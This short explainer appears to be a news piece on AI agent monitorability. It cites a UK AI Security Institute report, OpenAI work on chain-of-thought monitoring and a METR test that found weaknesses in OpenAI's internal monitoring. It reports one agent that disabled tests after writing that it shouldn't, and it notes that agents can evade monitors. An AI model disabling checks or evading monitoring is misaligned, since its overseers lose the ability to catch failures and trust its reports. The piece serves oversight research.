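Better monitors may not be enough if agents become harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute published on December 2, calls an agent monitorable "to the extent that it can be caught" when it does something undesirable. The institute, a government research body, has tracked the properties that make agents monitorable while testing new models before their release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

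Monitors can read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. An agent that deletes a test might have a good reason or might be hiding a failure, and its reasoning may reveal which. In one of the Transluce cases, an agent wrote that it shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them anyway. Agents can also evade monitors, and METR reports that a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses.

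An earlier UK AISI report, from May, concluded that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken and that newer methods aren't yet ready to compensate, but that developers can take practical steps now to preserve the methods that work. The December results make those steps more urgent for after-the-fact review, which often relies on what an agent wrote about its intentions. Auto mode's classifier would be less affected because it never reads the agent's reasoning. It would still block an upload of passwords to an unknown address, whatever the agent had written.
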